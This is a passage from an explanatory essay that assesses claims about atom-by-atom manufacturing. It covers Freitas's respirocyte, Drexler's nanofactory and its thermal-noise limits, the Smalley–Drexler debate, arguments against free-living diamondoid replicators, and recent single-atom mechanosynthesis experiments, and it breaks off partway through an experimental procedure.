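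Even with that concession, biology may not have found the best compromise. Boland and Li (2010), in *Microstructural Characterisation and Wear Behaviour of Diamond Composite Materials*, describe how binders and finer grains have made industrial diamond much tougher. A physicist who joined the argument expected a hypothetical interlocking composite of diamond and graphene to outperform tooth, bone and silk, but by less than a factor of ten. For large structures, that seems a more sensible estimate of the advantage than the ratio between bond energies.

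### What natural selection could not reach

Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons why billions of years of evolution did not produce better materials, even if such materials are possible.

Selection is slow. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement's example, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 per cent takes 768 generations to spread through 100,000 interbreeding organisms, and has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. The time follows from the formula 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, where *N* is the population and *s* is the advantage. (The supplement also gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but the formula gives 921; the larger number belongs to an advantage of 1 per cent.)

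In evolution, new designs also begin as copying errors in old ones. A nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the whole neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and comes back up, about 15 feet in all. The same nerve took a direct route to the gills in fish, and no small mutation could reroute it as necks grew longer.

The third obstacle is that some changes help only in combination. If an improvement needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, one organism in 100,000 will have all five, which is too rare for selection to favour the set. A human engineer can make all five changes in one design.

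Weak bonds fit this account because they make proteins easier to modify. A mutation that swaps one amino acid in a loosely held protein often produces a slightly different shape that still works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a change to a rigid, densely bonded structure would be less likely to produce anything both new and useful. Drexler argued more generally, according to Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, that an evolving system has to tolerate changes to one part at a time and stay competitive after each one. Two meshing gears don't meet this requirement, because changing the teeth of one would jam both.

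Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* qualifies Drexler's argument. Mutations happen in the genome, so even an entirely mechanical body could evolve, provided that small changes in the genome produced other workable bodies. For example, if one gene set the tooth size for two meshing gears, they would still mesh after a mutation. Rigid machines could therefore evolve, but only after an unusual kind of genome had evolved.

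Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the rarity of wheels in nature, which he explains by pointing out that a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. He counts only three freely rotating examples that evolved: ATP synthase and the rotary motors of two kinds of microbial tail. bhauth answers with a longer list of rotating proteins, including several that unwind, copy or repair DNA and RNA. Some of these turn around a strand of DNA rather than spinning on an axle, so the count depends on the definition. bhauth also argues that wheels are rare because back-and-forth motion usually does the job with a smaller protein, but adds that such proteins are easier to evolve, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

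Bone is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He suggested that evolution could easily have missed enzymes capable of making diamond, because they might need only three things to go right at once. bhauth thinks the obstacle is chemical. Calcium and phosphate dissolve in water, and proteins can carry them to where bone is growing, but adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediates that enzymes cannot easily stabilise. Each carbon atom inside a diamond is bonded to four others. The fourth is especially hard to attach, because many of the usual reactions move a hydrogen atom or form a temporary double bond, and a carbon already bonded to three others in the diamond cannot form that double bond. A commenter with some knowledge of biochemistry proposed a few possible routes but agreed that all of them would be very hard.

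The evolutionary argument shows that a structure isn't necessarily impossible just because no organism has it, but it doesn't establish whether a particular improvement is achievable. Chemistry gives a simpler explanation for the absence of diamond bones, and mechanosynthesis would try to get around that chemistry by working away from water.

### An artificial red blood cell

In a 1998 medical journal paper, Freitas made one of the most detailed comparisons between a designed machine and a living cell. The machine, which he called a respirocyte, would do the work of a red blood cell, carrying oxygen to the tissues and helping to remove carbon dioxide. The oxygen bound to hemoglobin in a red cell is equivalent to gas at a pressure of 0.51 atmospheres, of which the tissues can draw on only 0.13 atmospheres.

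*Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) explains that the simplest replacement for a red blood cell would be a tiny tank of compressed oxygen. But such a tank would run out within minutes, and because it would not collect carbon dioxide, the blood would become dangerously acidic. Freitas therefore designed a sphere one micrometre across, made of 18 billion structural atoms, with separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and ballast water. Rotors on its surface have pockets that each hold one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up an oxygen molecule in the lungs and turns inward, and a rod pushes the molecule into the tank. In the tissues, the rotor runs backwards to release the oxygen. Twelve pumping stations burn glucose from the blood, sensors measure gas levels, and a small mechanical computer controls the device.

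The tanks hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas assumes that flawless diamond or sapphire can safely bear a stress of 100,000 atmospheres, about 10 gigapascals, and he describes the difference as a 100-fold safety margin. This is misleading because the stress in a tank's wall can be much higher than the pressure of the gas. For a thin-walled sphere, the stress is *pR*/2*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *R* the radius and *t* the wall's thickness. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas gives the example of a sphere with a radius of one micrometre and a wall 5 nanometres thick, holding gas at 1,000 atmospheres. The stress in that wall is 10 gigapascals, a fifth of what he took to be diamond's breaking point, so the margin against bursting is only fivefold.

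A respirocyte would be smaller and could have thicker walls. If all of its 18 billion atoms formed a single outer shell of diamond, the shell would be about 35 nanometres thick, and the stress would be about a fifteenth of the safe value. The real margin would be smaller, since many of the atoms are needed for machinery and internal walls. Still, this part of the design is fairly sound. The diamond needles that Nie and colleagues broke were 60 to 150 nanometres wide and withstood 65 to 125 gigapascals, more than the breaking strength Freitas had assumed.

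In *Species Respirocytes* (2000), Freitas says that a respirocyte can deliver 236 times more oxygen per unit of volume than natural red cells. By his other figures, it carries up to 1.51 billion oxygen molecules in about 0.52 cubic micrometres, equivalent to gas at roughly 120 atmospheres averaged over the whole device. That is about 235 times the equivalent figure for red cells, 0.51 atmospheres, so the 236 seems to compare oxygen stored, not delivered. Tissues can use all the oxygen in a respirocyte but only a quarter of what hemoglobin carries, so the ratio for oxygen delivered would be above 900. With a litre of half-strength respirocyte suspension in the blood, a resting person could hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

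These numbers are impressive almost entirely because the gas is compressed. An ordinary steel cylinder filled with oxygen at 200 atmospheres holds almost 400 times as much per unit of internal volume as red cells do. The doubtful parts of the design are the pumps, sensors and computer that a tank one micrometre wide would need to do a blood cell's job.

A design on paper can show that a machine breaks no known physical law and has enough room, power and strength for its task. It can also reveal requirements that an inventor might have missed, such as the need to remove carbon dioxide. Calculation is much less informative about how the parts would behave together in real blood, including whether proteins would clog the rotors. Freitas cites only preliminary tests of how well the body tolerates diamond surfaces. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* he warns that diamond vessels full of compressed oxygen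 are potentially flammable, even explosive, although he calculates that a single bursting respirocyte would do little harm. Living red cells are extremely soft, and according to *Biosynthetic blood surrogates*, a review of real blood substitutes, their shape and flexibility affect how they move through blood vessels. Hard spheres would move differently. The tenfold redundancy of the design's components protects against random breakdowns but not against a mistake that every copy shares.

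Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design might well fail, but argue that a thousand failed designs don't matter if one works, as with early aircraft. This argument is persuasive when the goal is as loose as "carry more oxygen than blood does", but it gets weaker as requirements are added, because a single design has to meet all of them. Nobody can learn how to build a respirocyte just by calculating how it would perform.

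### Where designed machines have the edge

Designed machines have a clear advantage over living ones because they can be made from a wider range of materials. Cells work in water, at modest temperatures, with ingredients they can dissolve and transport. Industry makes steel, silicon chips and diamond, none of which any known organism produces.

Diamond's advantage in stiffness is also secure. Its Young's modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists stretching, is about 1,000 gigapascals, compared with 70 to 110 for tooth enamel and about 20 for dense bone. *Lightweight Structural Biomaterials with Excellent Mechanical Performance* gives a figure of up to 10 for spider silk. Unlike strength, stiffness depends little on cracks, so it is much the same in a needle and a plate. Stiffness would be valuable in a molecular machine because stiff parts wobble less under thermal motion.

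Designed machines might also be faster than living ones. Transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons, which proves that fast switches are possible. But transistors are currently made in enormous factories, so the comparison doesn't show whether a microscopic machine could make its own.

Toughness depends on the size of the part and on how the load is applied, and engineers often improve it by copying the layered structures of shell and bone. Living things are currently far better at self-repair. Bone continually rebuilds itself. *A review on flexible self-healing thermoelectric devices* reports that a broken piece of single-crystal diamond regains less than 7 per cent of its strength when the surfaces are pressed together, and a specially structured diamond composite regains about 34 per cent. The organic chemist pointed out that a cell can also break a damaged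 protein down into amino acids and reuse them, while a damaged diamond part would have to be taken apart atom by atom. A designed machine could carry spare parts instead, but something would have to make and fit them.

Softness is often an advantage in water. Weak forces make it easy for an enzyme to release its product, and many enzymes change shape around the molecules they work on. Stiffness can make a catalyst more active if it doesn't block the reacting molecules, but the small rigid catalysts that chemists have made are generally less active than enzymes. A protein engineer in the discussion expected that a protein-like molecule with a covalently fixed shape would work across a much wider range of temperatures and solvents. That would help a machine in a hot reactor or an organic solvent, but would add little inside a living body.

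The advantages that seem most likely to be real would be most useful in a sealed factory with purified ingredients and a power supply. Outdoors, a machine would have to compete with organisms in the areas where designers have so far achieved the least.

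## How atom-by-atom manufacturing is supposed to work

*Nanosystems*, the 1992 book that contains Drexler's targets for strong nanotechnology, also describes a sealed factory that might meet them. Early versions of some chapters appeared in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991). The book begins with physics, such as how much small parts shake from heat and how often a machine would put an atom in the wrong place. It then covers bearings, motors, computers, whole factories and ways of developing them. Nobody had built any of these machines when the book was published, so its evidence is almost all calculation. The factory has still not been built.

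### From feedstock to product

The factory's raw material would be a solution of small organic molecules. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, most of it could be a simple hydrocarbon such as propane or acetylene, with small amounts of other molecules to supply elements such as nitrogen and silicon. (The collaboration is a loose group of researchers, started by Freitas and Merkle, who hoped to build such a factory.) The factory would also need electricity and cooling.

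The factory first has to sort the molecules. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, record a debate in Nottingham at which David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, explained how "sorting rotors" like those on Freitas's respirocyte would do this. The rotors would sit in the wall between the solution and the factory's interior and pass the right molecules to a conveyor, which would hold them in a fixed orientation. Several rotors in a row would purify the supply further. If each let through one in a thousand of the wrong molecules that reached it, and their mistakes were independent, five in a row would let through one in a quadrillion.

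Inside the factory, machinery controls the path and orientation of every molecule, so which molecules meet doesn't depend on chance collisions. Heat still makes all the molecules vibrate. Engineers in this field call such an environment "eutactic".

The factory then attaches the molecules to tools and makes them reactive. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler describes two ways of bringing a tool to its target. In a molecular mill, belts and rollers carry tools and workpieces into contact. Each mill repeats the same operation, so it suits standard parts. The other way uses a manipulator, a programmable arm that can add a reactive group wherever the product needs one.

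A bond forms when the machinery presses the reactive group against the chosen site. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, illustrates one reaction that Drexler proposed for adding a carbon atom:

1. The tip of the tool holds the atom by a double bond. The atom has two electrons that it isn't sharing, which makes it extremely reactive.
2. The arm moves it onto a strained double bond in the workpiece, where it attaches itself without any push over an energy barrier.
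3. The arm twists by 90 degrees. Half of the double bond between atom and tool only holds while the two ends line up, so the twist breaks that half.
4. The arm pulls away and breaks the other half. By then the atom has two bonds to the workpiece and only one to the tool, so it should stay behind.

The arm then needs a fresh tool. In a popular description by Drexler, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the used tool travels back down a tube inside the arm and a new one comes up.

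According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a single arm working at a million atoms per second would take over a billion years to build a gram of product. The factory therefore has enormous numbers of mills working in parallel. They make blocks a tenth of a micrometre to one micrometre across, and manipulators join these into larger blocks. The whole system has ten stages, in which progressively larger and slower machines assemble larger parts. Drexler calls this convergent assembly. If a car had a thousand parts, each with a thousand smaller parts, and so on, only ten levels would separate the car from its molecules.

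### What the factory could do, on paper

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces the list of capabilities that opens Drexler's book. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises the factory design and its error rates.

| Quantity | Figure from the book | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of positioning | about 0.1 nanometres | A carbon–carbon bond is about 0.15 nanometres long |
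| Speed of one device | over a million operations a second | A fast enzyme handles almost a million molecules a second |
| Errors in a mature system | about one in 10<sup>15</sup> operations | A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms |
| Cooling | about 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre at room temperature | An electric kettle uses 2 to 3 kilowatts |
| Output | about 1 kilogram an hour from about 1 kilogram of machinery | Some bacteria double in 20 minutes in rich conditions |

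The speed comes from the small size of the parts. If an arm is a millionth as long and its tip moves just as fast, it completes a million times as many strokes per second. Drexler argues that output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor.

The output figure is consistent with the speed. Placing the atoms of a kilogram of carbon one at a time in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion devices, each working at a million operations a second. If each device had ten million atoms, roughly the size of Drexler's manipulator arm with its supports, together they would weigh only two or three grams. That leaves almost the whole kilogram of machinery for sorting, cooling, control and the later stages. The machinery could therefore reach its hourly output without running the arms as fast as possible, provided all the other equipment works.

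At an error rate of one in a trillion, a kilogram of carbon would have about 50 trillion atoms out of place, and roughly one in six blocks a micrometre across would have a flaw. Drexler gave that rate in his 1991 popular account, but said that large products could have just a few atoms out of place. At one in 10<sup>15</sup>, only about one block in 6,000 would have a flaw. There would still be billions of errors per kilogram, so the factory would need spare parts and duplicate production lines.

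The heat figure is how much Drexler thought a coolant could remove, and a factory might produce much less. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that another proposed assembler would waste about 56 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, assuming that forming each bond wastes as much energy as the bond contains. At that rate, a factory making a kilogram an hour would give off about 16 kilowatts of heat, as much as six or seven electric kettles.

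### A fixed factory and a free-roaming assembler

The assembler in *Engines of Creation* was a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, and it followed instructions on a tape. *Nanosystems* still includes a small assembler, in a chapter on how to develop the technology. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and fit in a cube 100 nanometres on a side. It would float freely, but its workspace would be sealed and chemically inert. It would not need to be nearly as accurate as the mature factory, and could make one error in every 100 million operations. If each atom took one operation, about four in five copies of the machine would have every atom in place.

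By Drexler's figures, the devices in the factory could together make the parts for a second factory in about an hour, though no single device could copy itself. Somebody would have to keep supplying purified chemicals, power and cooling.

These output figures don't apply to a replicator living outdoors without such supplies. It would also have to keep dirt and air away from its reactive tools and copy all the equipment it needed to operate on its own.

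### Thermal noise and stiffness

Heat makes every part of a molecular machine shake. Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that heat is a much more serious limit on these machines than quantum uncertainty, which critics used to worry might make them unreliable.

The size of the shaking follows from a short calculation. Any part that springs back when pushed behaves like a spring, and its stiffness is the force needed to move it by a given distance, in newtons per metre (N/m). On average, thermal motion stores an energy of ½*kT* in the spring in each direction, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A spring displaced by a distance *x* stores ½ × stiffness × *x*². Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

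positional spread = √(*kT* / stiffness)

At 300 K, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The spread is about 0.02 nanometres with a stiffness of 10 N/m, and about 0.2 nanometres with 0.1 N/m, which is longer than a typical bond.

Making the arm a hundred times stiffer narrows the spread only tenfold, but it reduces errors far more, because displacements follow a bell curve and large ones are very rare. Suppose the wrong site is 0.15 nanometres to one side of the right one. An arm with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m would stray that far nearly one time in four, while one with a stiffness of 10 N/m would do so less than once in a trillion tries.

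Drexler's manipulator is short and thick to make it stiff. It is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and has about four million atoms, not counting its base and controls. The stiffness of a simple rod against bending increases with the fourth power of its width and decreases with the cube of its length. A solid diamond rod of the manipulator's size, held at one end, would have a stiffness of about 120 N/m at the tip. A plastic rod of the same size, a thousandth as stiff, would have about 0.12 N/m, which is too little for placing atoms. A real arm would be softer than a solid rod because it has joints and hollow spaces, but a diamond arm could lose much of the rod's stiffness and still be stiff enough.

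Softer machines could still position larger pieces. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, Drexler (2015) calculates that a stiffness of 0.25 N/m keeps misplacements below one in 10<sup>14</sup> when the sites are a nanometre apart. The required stiffness is inversely proportional to the square of the spacing, so the same reliability at 0.15 nanometres would take about 11 N/m.

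The machine in that talk is much closer to biology than the 1992 factory is. It is a box 50 to 100 nanometres across, built from protein or DNA, and it works in liquid. A tool activates chosen sites on the product, then the operator washes in one kind of building block. The blocks drift until they bind to the active sites, so the machine doesn't have to carry or hold them. The operator then repeats this with other kinds of block. Drexler suggested, with a question mark, that the machine might produce its own weight each day, at least 24 times slower than the factory.

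Microscopes with very sharp tips already position single atoms at room temperature despite thermal noise, as one reply in *the hard limits of hard nanotech* points out. But such a microscope is enormous and heavy compared with a molecular arm. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones accepts Drexler's method of calculating thermal noise, but notes that Drexler's book applies it to only one engineering design, the tip of a positioner. He thinks keeping the spread in the tip's position smaller than an atom is necessary but may not be enough. In a complete machine the gears, frame and mounting all shake at once, and Jones wanted simulations of fairly complex mechanisms that included this. His objection applies to every design that positions parts mechanically, including the sealed factory, since a vacuum doesn't stop a solid from vibrating.

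### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known criticism came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that nanometre-sized robots would never arrive. Smalley argued that the atoms in a chemical reaction all affect each other, so an assembler would have to control many of them at once. It would need several manipulators, or "fingers", and because these are made of atoms too, they would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would cling to the finger that carried it and the assembler often couldn't release it in the right place.

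Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions have only two participants, so a surface can hold one and a single tool can hold the other. The atoms within each molecule are already bonded together, so they don't need separate fingers to hold them. Atoms do stick to the tool in some reactions, but a designer can choose others. The twist-and-pull reaction is an attempt to avoid this sticking. The reply also pointed to the ribosome, which positions molecules and joins them despite both supposed problems. By 1999, Ho and Lee at Cornell University, working at 13 degrees above absolute zero, had used a microscope tip to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule, carry it to an iron atom and bond the two.

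These replies refute the claim that fat and sticky fingers make assemblers impossible in principle. In the exchange of letters that Baum introduces, printed in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley largely moved to a different objection. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes only work in water, so they can't build anything that water would destroy. Living things have never made silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If Drexler's tools worked without water, Smalley argued, Drexler would have to explain a vast area of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

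Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the reacting molecules together, and atomic groups placed next to the reactive site could act as a solvent or a catalyst. Keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions.

Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was too broad. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reports Drexler's reply that chemists had been using enzymes outside water since 1984. Industry also grows diamond from hot gas, without water or enzymes. In a June 2004 letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. But none of this shows that an arm in a vacuum can build a useful variety of things. An enzyme in an organic solvent still makes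 ordinary enzyme products, and the gas that grows diamond doesn't put each atom in a chosen place.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction, but usually the wrong one. To produce the right one, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and an arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

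A short list of reactions might be enough. A ribosome makes every protein in the body by forming the same kind of bond between twenty kinds of amino acid. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration completed a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools. The group checked each step for the unwanted reactions it considered plausible, and concluded that the sequences and tools could build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. This is a direct answer to Smalley, but the group wanted to build the factory, and its quantum-chemical calculations still needed testing.

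Reliability is the harder part of the challenge. The chance that a reaction takes a wrong path falls exponentially as the energy barrier along that path rises. If the right and wrong paths are otherwise equally likely, an error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> at room temperature requires the wrong path's barrier to be about 86 kilojoules per mole higher than the right one's, and an error rate of one in 100 million requires it to be about 46 higher. Both figures are well below the 300 to 350 kilojoules per mole needed to break a carbon–carbon bond, so they are not absurd. But every step needs a margin like this against every possible mistake, including any that nobody thought to calculate. This applies to the sealed factory as much as to a free-living machine.

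### Working against the grain

At the Nottingham debate, Jones argued that Drexler's mechanical designs don't use the best way to build at this scale, though he doesn't think they break any law of physics. Mechanical engineering mostly applies Newton's second law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. A protein in water instead follows the Langevin equation, in which friction and random collisions with the surrounding water dominate.

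Biology uses the random motion and strong surface attraction that a mechanical engineer would try to suppress. Together they allow self-assembly, in which parts with sticky patches jostle about until the right patches meet. Muscle works because collisions with water make a soft molecule change shape. Jones put the efficiency of ATP synthase at over 95 per cent and gave this as a reason to learn from biology.

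J. Storrs Hall, an engineer on the other side of the debate, used the same molecule, ATP synthase, as evidence for mechanical engineering. Evolution has produced shafts and motors like these only at very small scales, and Hall thought this showed that nanoscale physics suits machinery. Both men are partly right. The molecule proves that shafts and motors can work at this size, but it is soft and wet, so it doesn't prove that a stiff, dry version would work.

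Jones limited his argument to environments at about 300 K with water present, and said that a very cold, ultra-high vacuum would impose different constraints. Sealing the factory and pumping it out removes the viscosity, the bombardment by water molecules and the proteins that stick to surfaces in the body. Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* says that the gears of medical robots would similarly sit in sealed housings, and that engineers can alter how strongly proteins cling to a surface.

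A vacuum doesn't reduce friction, though, and it can make sticking worse because surfaces attract each other more strongly with nothing between them. A factory at room temperature would contain vast numbers of surfaces in close contact. In Physics World, Jones warns that it will be difficult to make them slide past one another without sticking or excessive friction. Engineers who make microscopic machines on silicon chips have already run into this problem. Some of these machines last well, bhauth notes, but they vibrate and hardly slide at all.

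*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies that designers have known about sticking since at least 1959 and have calculated which components should still work. Drexler's bearings use smooth, stiff surfaces whose atoms don't line up. As the shaft turns, some atoms climb over bumps while others come down, so the forces nearly cancel. Hall showed simulations of a bearing that ran with almost no applied torque once it was up to speed, and of a gear set that was over 90 per cent efficient in the right conditions. The gear set's springy shafts also made it ring, and he said such machines would need damping. These simulations show that particular parts could run smoothly if built perfectly, but they don't cover a factory full of interacting parts.

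In an interview excerpted in Foresight Institute's *what kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones says he has come to think that shrinking mechanical engineering to the atomic scale will be far harder than many of Drexler's followers believe. The record since then mostly supports him. A July 2026 addition to *Nanotechnology* (1995), a web essay by a former believer in Drexler's vision, observes that even people Drexler inspired ended up working on wetter, more chemical projects. Funding probably explains part of this, since the main American programme excluded molecular manufacturing, but researchers also tend to choose projects where they can get results.

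### Bare surfaces and stray molecules

*The hard limits of hard nanotech* quotes a warning that the outer one or two layers of a tiny spherical diamond crystal will rearrange into graphite. The reply cites adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen atoms attached to all its free bonds, as an example. Adamantane can melt at 270 °C and crystallise again without turning into graphite.

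This is a good answer for finished parts, because a builder can cap their surfaces with hydrogen, but it is less complete for parts under construction. To add a carbon atom, the factory has to expose a reactive site, which could bond to a neighbouring atom before the carbon is added. Small diamond shapes are clearly possible, but a designer would have to check each intermediate shape as well as the final one.

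An exposed site could also react with a stray molecule. A chamber 100 nanometres on a side would contain about 25,000 molecules of air at normal pressure. Even one left inside would cross the chamber billions of times a second until it stuck to something, and if it were oxygen, it could easily ruin a tool or a workpiece. The factory would need excellent seals and purification, and a way to find and replace damaged tools. It could do most of the cleaning once, with large pumps outside, whereas a microscopic replicator in the open would have to keep its own chamber clean while constantly taking in dirty raw material. Foresight Institute describes such difficulties as research challenges rather than showstoppers. That seems fair for a factory, where engineers can add equipment until the problem is under control, but a tiny self-contained machine has little room for any.

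### Pushed back towards biology

bhauth's argument against self-replicating nanobots is largely about what a machine would need in order to live in the open. It runs roughly as follows.

- A replicator has to make many different chemicals from whatever it finds, so it needs catalysts that pick out particular molecules.
- To grip one molecule, change it and let it go, a catalyst has to change shape. That takes a mixture of strong bonds and weaker ones that can shift, which means organic molecules at moderate temperatures.
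- The replicator needs a liquid inside, because its parts would clump together if they were dry, and a vacuum would leak every time material came in.
- Water is the best liquid available. It dissolves ions, takes part in many useful reactions and is easy to find.

By this point the replicator has enzymes in water and something like a ribosome to make them, so it is more or less a cell. bhauth thinks a rigid positioning arm would add little, because an enzyme on its end would move around too much for accurate work, and the arm would mainly be useful for making more arms.

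Using diamond creates two more problems for the replicator. The chemicals that can add carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures would destroy any enzymes they touched. A machine with a diamond shell would also have trouble opening it to release a copy of itself, because there is no easy way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature.

Several of these steps are disputable. Drexler's sorting rotor can use a rod to push a molecule out of its pocket, which would do mechanically what an enzyme does by changing shape. bhauth objects that a rigid tool can't detect whether a reaction has taken place. *Nanosystems* proposes mechanical probes that would check the shape and position of a part, but nobody has shown that they would work. A replicator could bring power into a vacuum chamber as electricity or through a turning shaft, without letting fuel molecules in. Each obstacle depends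 on a particular solution to the previous one, so a design that changed several things together might avoid some of them.

The argument is therefore not a proof, but it makes a free-living diamondoid replicator look much harder to build than a factory. Yudkowsky's airborne, solar-powered diamondoid machines would face nearly every problem on the list. A fixed factory would not have to gather its own raw materials and energy, because people (or an AI that controlled a chemical plant) could supply purified ingredients and power. It would still face one difficulty that bhauth raises, which is making, handling and recharging extremely reactive tools without contaminating them.

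A mixed system might get around part of the argument. Wet, cell-like machinery could gather food and multiply, while dry machinery did the few jobs that cells can't. The dry parts wouldn't have to reproduce as quickly as bacteria to be worth having. People build chip factories, which are also slow and expensive, because of what the chips can do. The system would still need a way to protect its dry machinery from its wet surroundings.

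### The 2006 verdict

Congress ordered the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The council considered molecular manufacturing in that review, published in 2006. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which was looking for research money, quotes the relevant passage at length.

The committee thought self-assembly could make simple materials and devices. It doubted that simple self-assembly would be enough for complex objects in large quantities, since the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. That doubt was some encouragement to people who wanted to position molecules mechanically. But the committee also found it difficult to predict reliably the range of reactions bottom-up manufacturing could achieve, or its error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It knew of theoretical calculations of efficiency,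 but no experimental results that could support a reliable prediction.

Speed and error rate are among the most important figures in Drexler's book, so the verdict was a serious criticism of anyone who treated them as settled. The committee recommended experiments to supply "ground truth for abstract models", and did not conclude that the factory was impossible. Eighteen years later, Rintamaki, who sympathised with Drexler and wanted to do such experiments himself, judged that the book's mathematics worked well enough to be interesting, but he could find only a handful of published experiments that tested it.

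## What experiments in placing single atoms have shown

Researchers have now done the kind of experiments the National Research Council recommended in 2006. Since August 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has released a series of papers in which its researchers remove single atoms from a silicon crystal, or add carbon to it two atoms at a time, by pressing molecules against it. This is mechanosynthesis, the process Drexler's factory would depend on. The papers include success rates for individual steps.

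### Moving atoms with a microscope

The main instrument in this work is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented in the early 1980s. It holds a sharp metal tip within about a nanometre of a surface and applies a small voltage. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current drops roughly tenfold for each extra tenth of a nanometre. As the tip scans the surface, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and these movements are recorded to make an image that can show single atoms. The image shows where electrons tunnel easily, so a bright spot isn't necessarily a high point, and researchers have to work out which atoms produced it.

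The tip can also move atoms. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM reported positioning xenon atoms on nickel, where only weak forces held them. By the mid-1990s other researchers were using electrons from the tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon, breaking covalent bonds. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers then let molecules from a gas attach where the hydrogen had been removed, and used this to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon and make transistors from them. But gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and so far the method has placed only a few elements with atomic precision.

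Researchers had also broken and formed covalent bonds mechanically before the Ottawa experiments. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan removed single atoms from a silicon surface by pressing on them with an atomic force microscope, which senses the force on its tip, and put atoms back into the gaps. Five years later some of the same researchers drew patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface, but neither method built anything up from the surface.

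An ordinary metal tip is a poor chemical tool, because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at its point, and touching a surface can rearrange them. Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who helped publish the 2005 debate, was sceptical of Drexler's larger plans but thought some of the chemistry was worth testing. In 2008 he won British public funding to try reactions that Freitas and Merkle had calculated for diamond. The programme produced no diamond structure, and much of the group's published work was on silicon. A 2012 paper from the programme examined how the state of the tip affects measurements.

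Papers on diamond mechanosynthesis then almost stopped appearing in journals. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), Damian Allis, a scientist at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, writes that the field's last paper came out in 2011 and that patent applications replaced papers. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's main experimental papers, and the Canadian government has paid for part of the work.

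### Turning the microscope around

To get around the problem of the unknown tip, the company stopped using the tip as the tool. Its August 2025 paper, by Taleana Huff and colleagues, introduced "molecular tools" that stand on a silicon surface. The first was a germanium atom with four identical arms. Three arms bond to the silicon and the fourth points away from it. Removing an iodine atom from the fourth arm leaves a reactive carbon group that could give or receive a fragment. Microscope images and X-ray measurements supported the design, but the experiments dealt with attaching the tools and did not yet use them to build anything.

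Barrera and colleagues added the other half of the method in December 2025. They call it inverted-mode STM, and it works as follows.

1. The probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to about 1,200 °C blunts its point into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. This terrace is the build site, and for some experiments the researchers cover it with hydrogen.
2. Tool molecules stand here and there on a flat piece of silicon facing the probe. Each has a rigid cage, three legs that grip the silicon and, at the top, two carbon atoms with an iodine cap.
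3. The molecules are much sharper than the blunt probe, so when the probe passes over one of them, the microscope produces an image of the probe. The operators choose a molecule that gives a clear image, which suggests that it is standing upright.
4. Away from the build site, they raise the voltage until the iodine comes off. The exposed carbon atom now has an unpaired electron and will readily form a bond.
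5. They line up the tool with the chosen atom, set the voltage to zero, move the two surfaces together by a fixed distance and pull them apart again. Then they take another image. If nothing has changed, they go 50 picometres (a twentieth of a nanometre) deeper and repeat.
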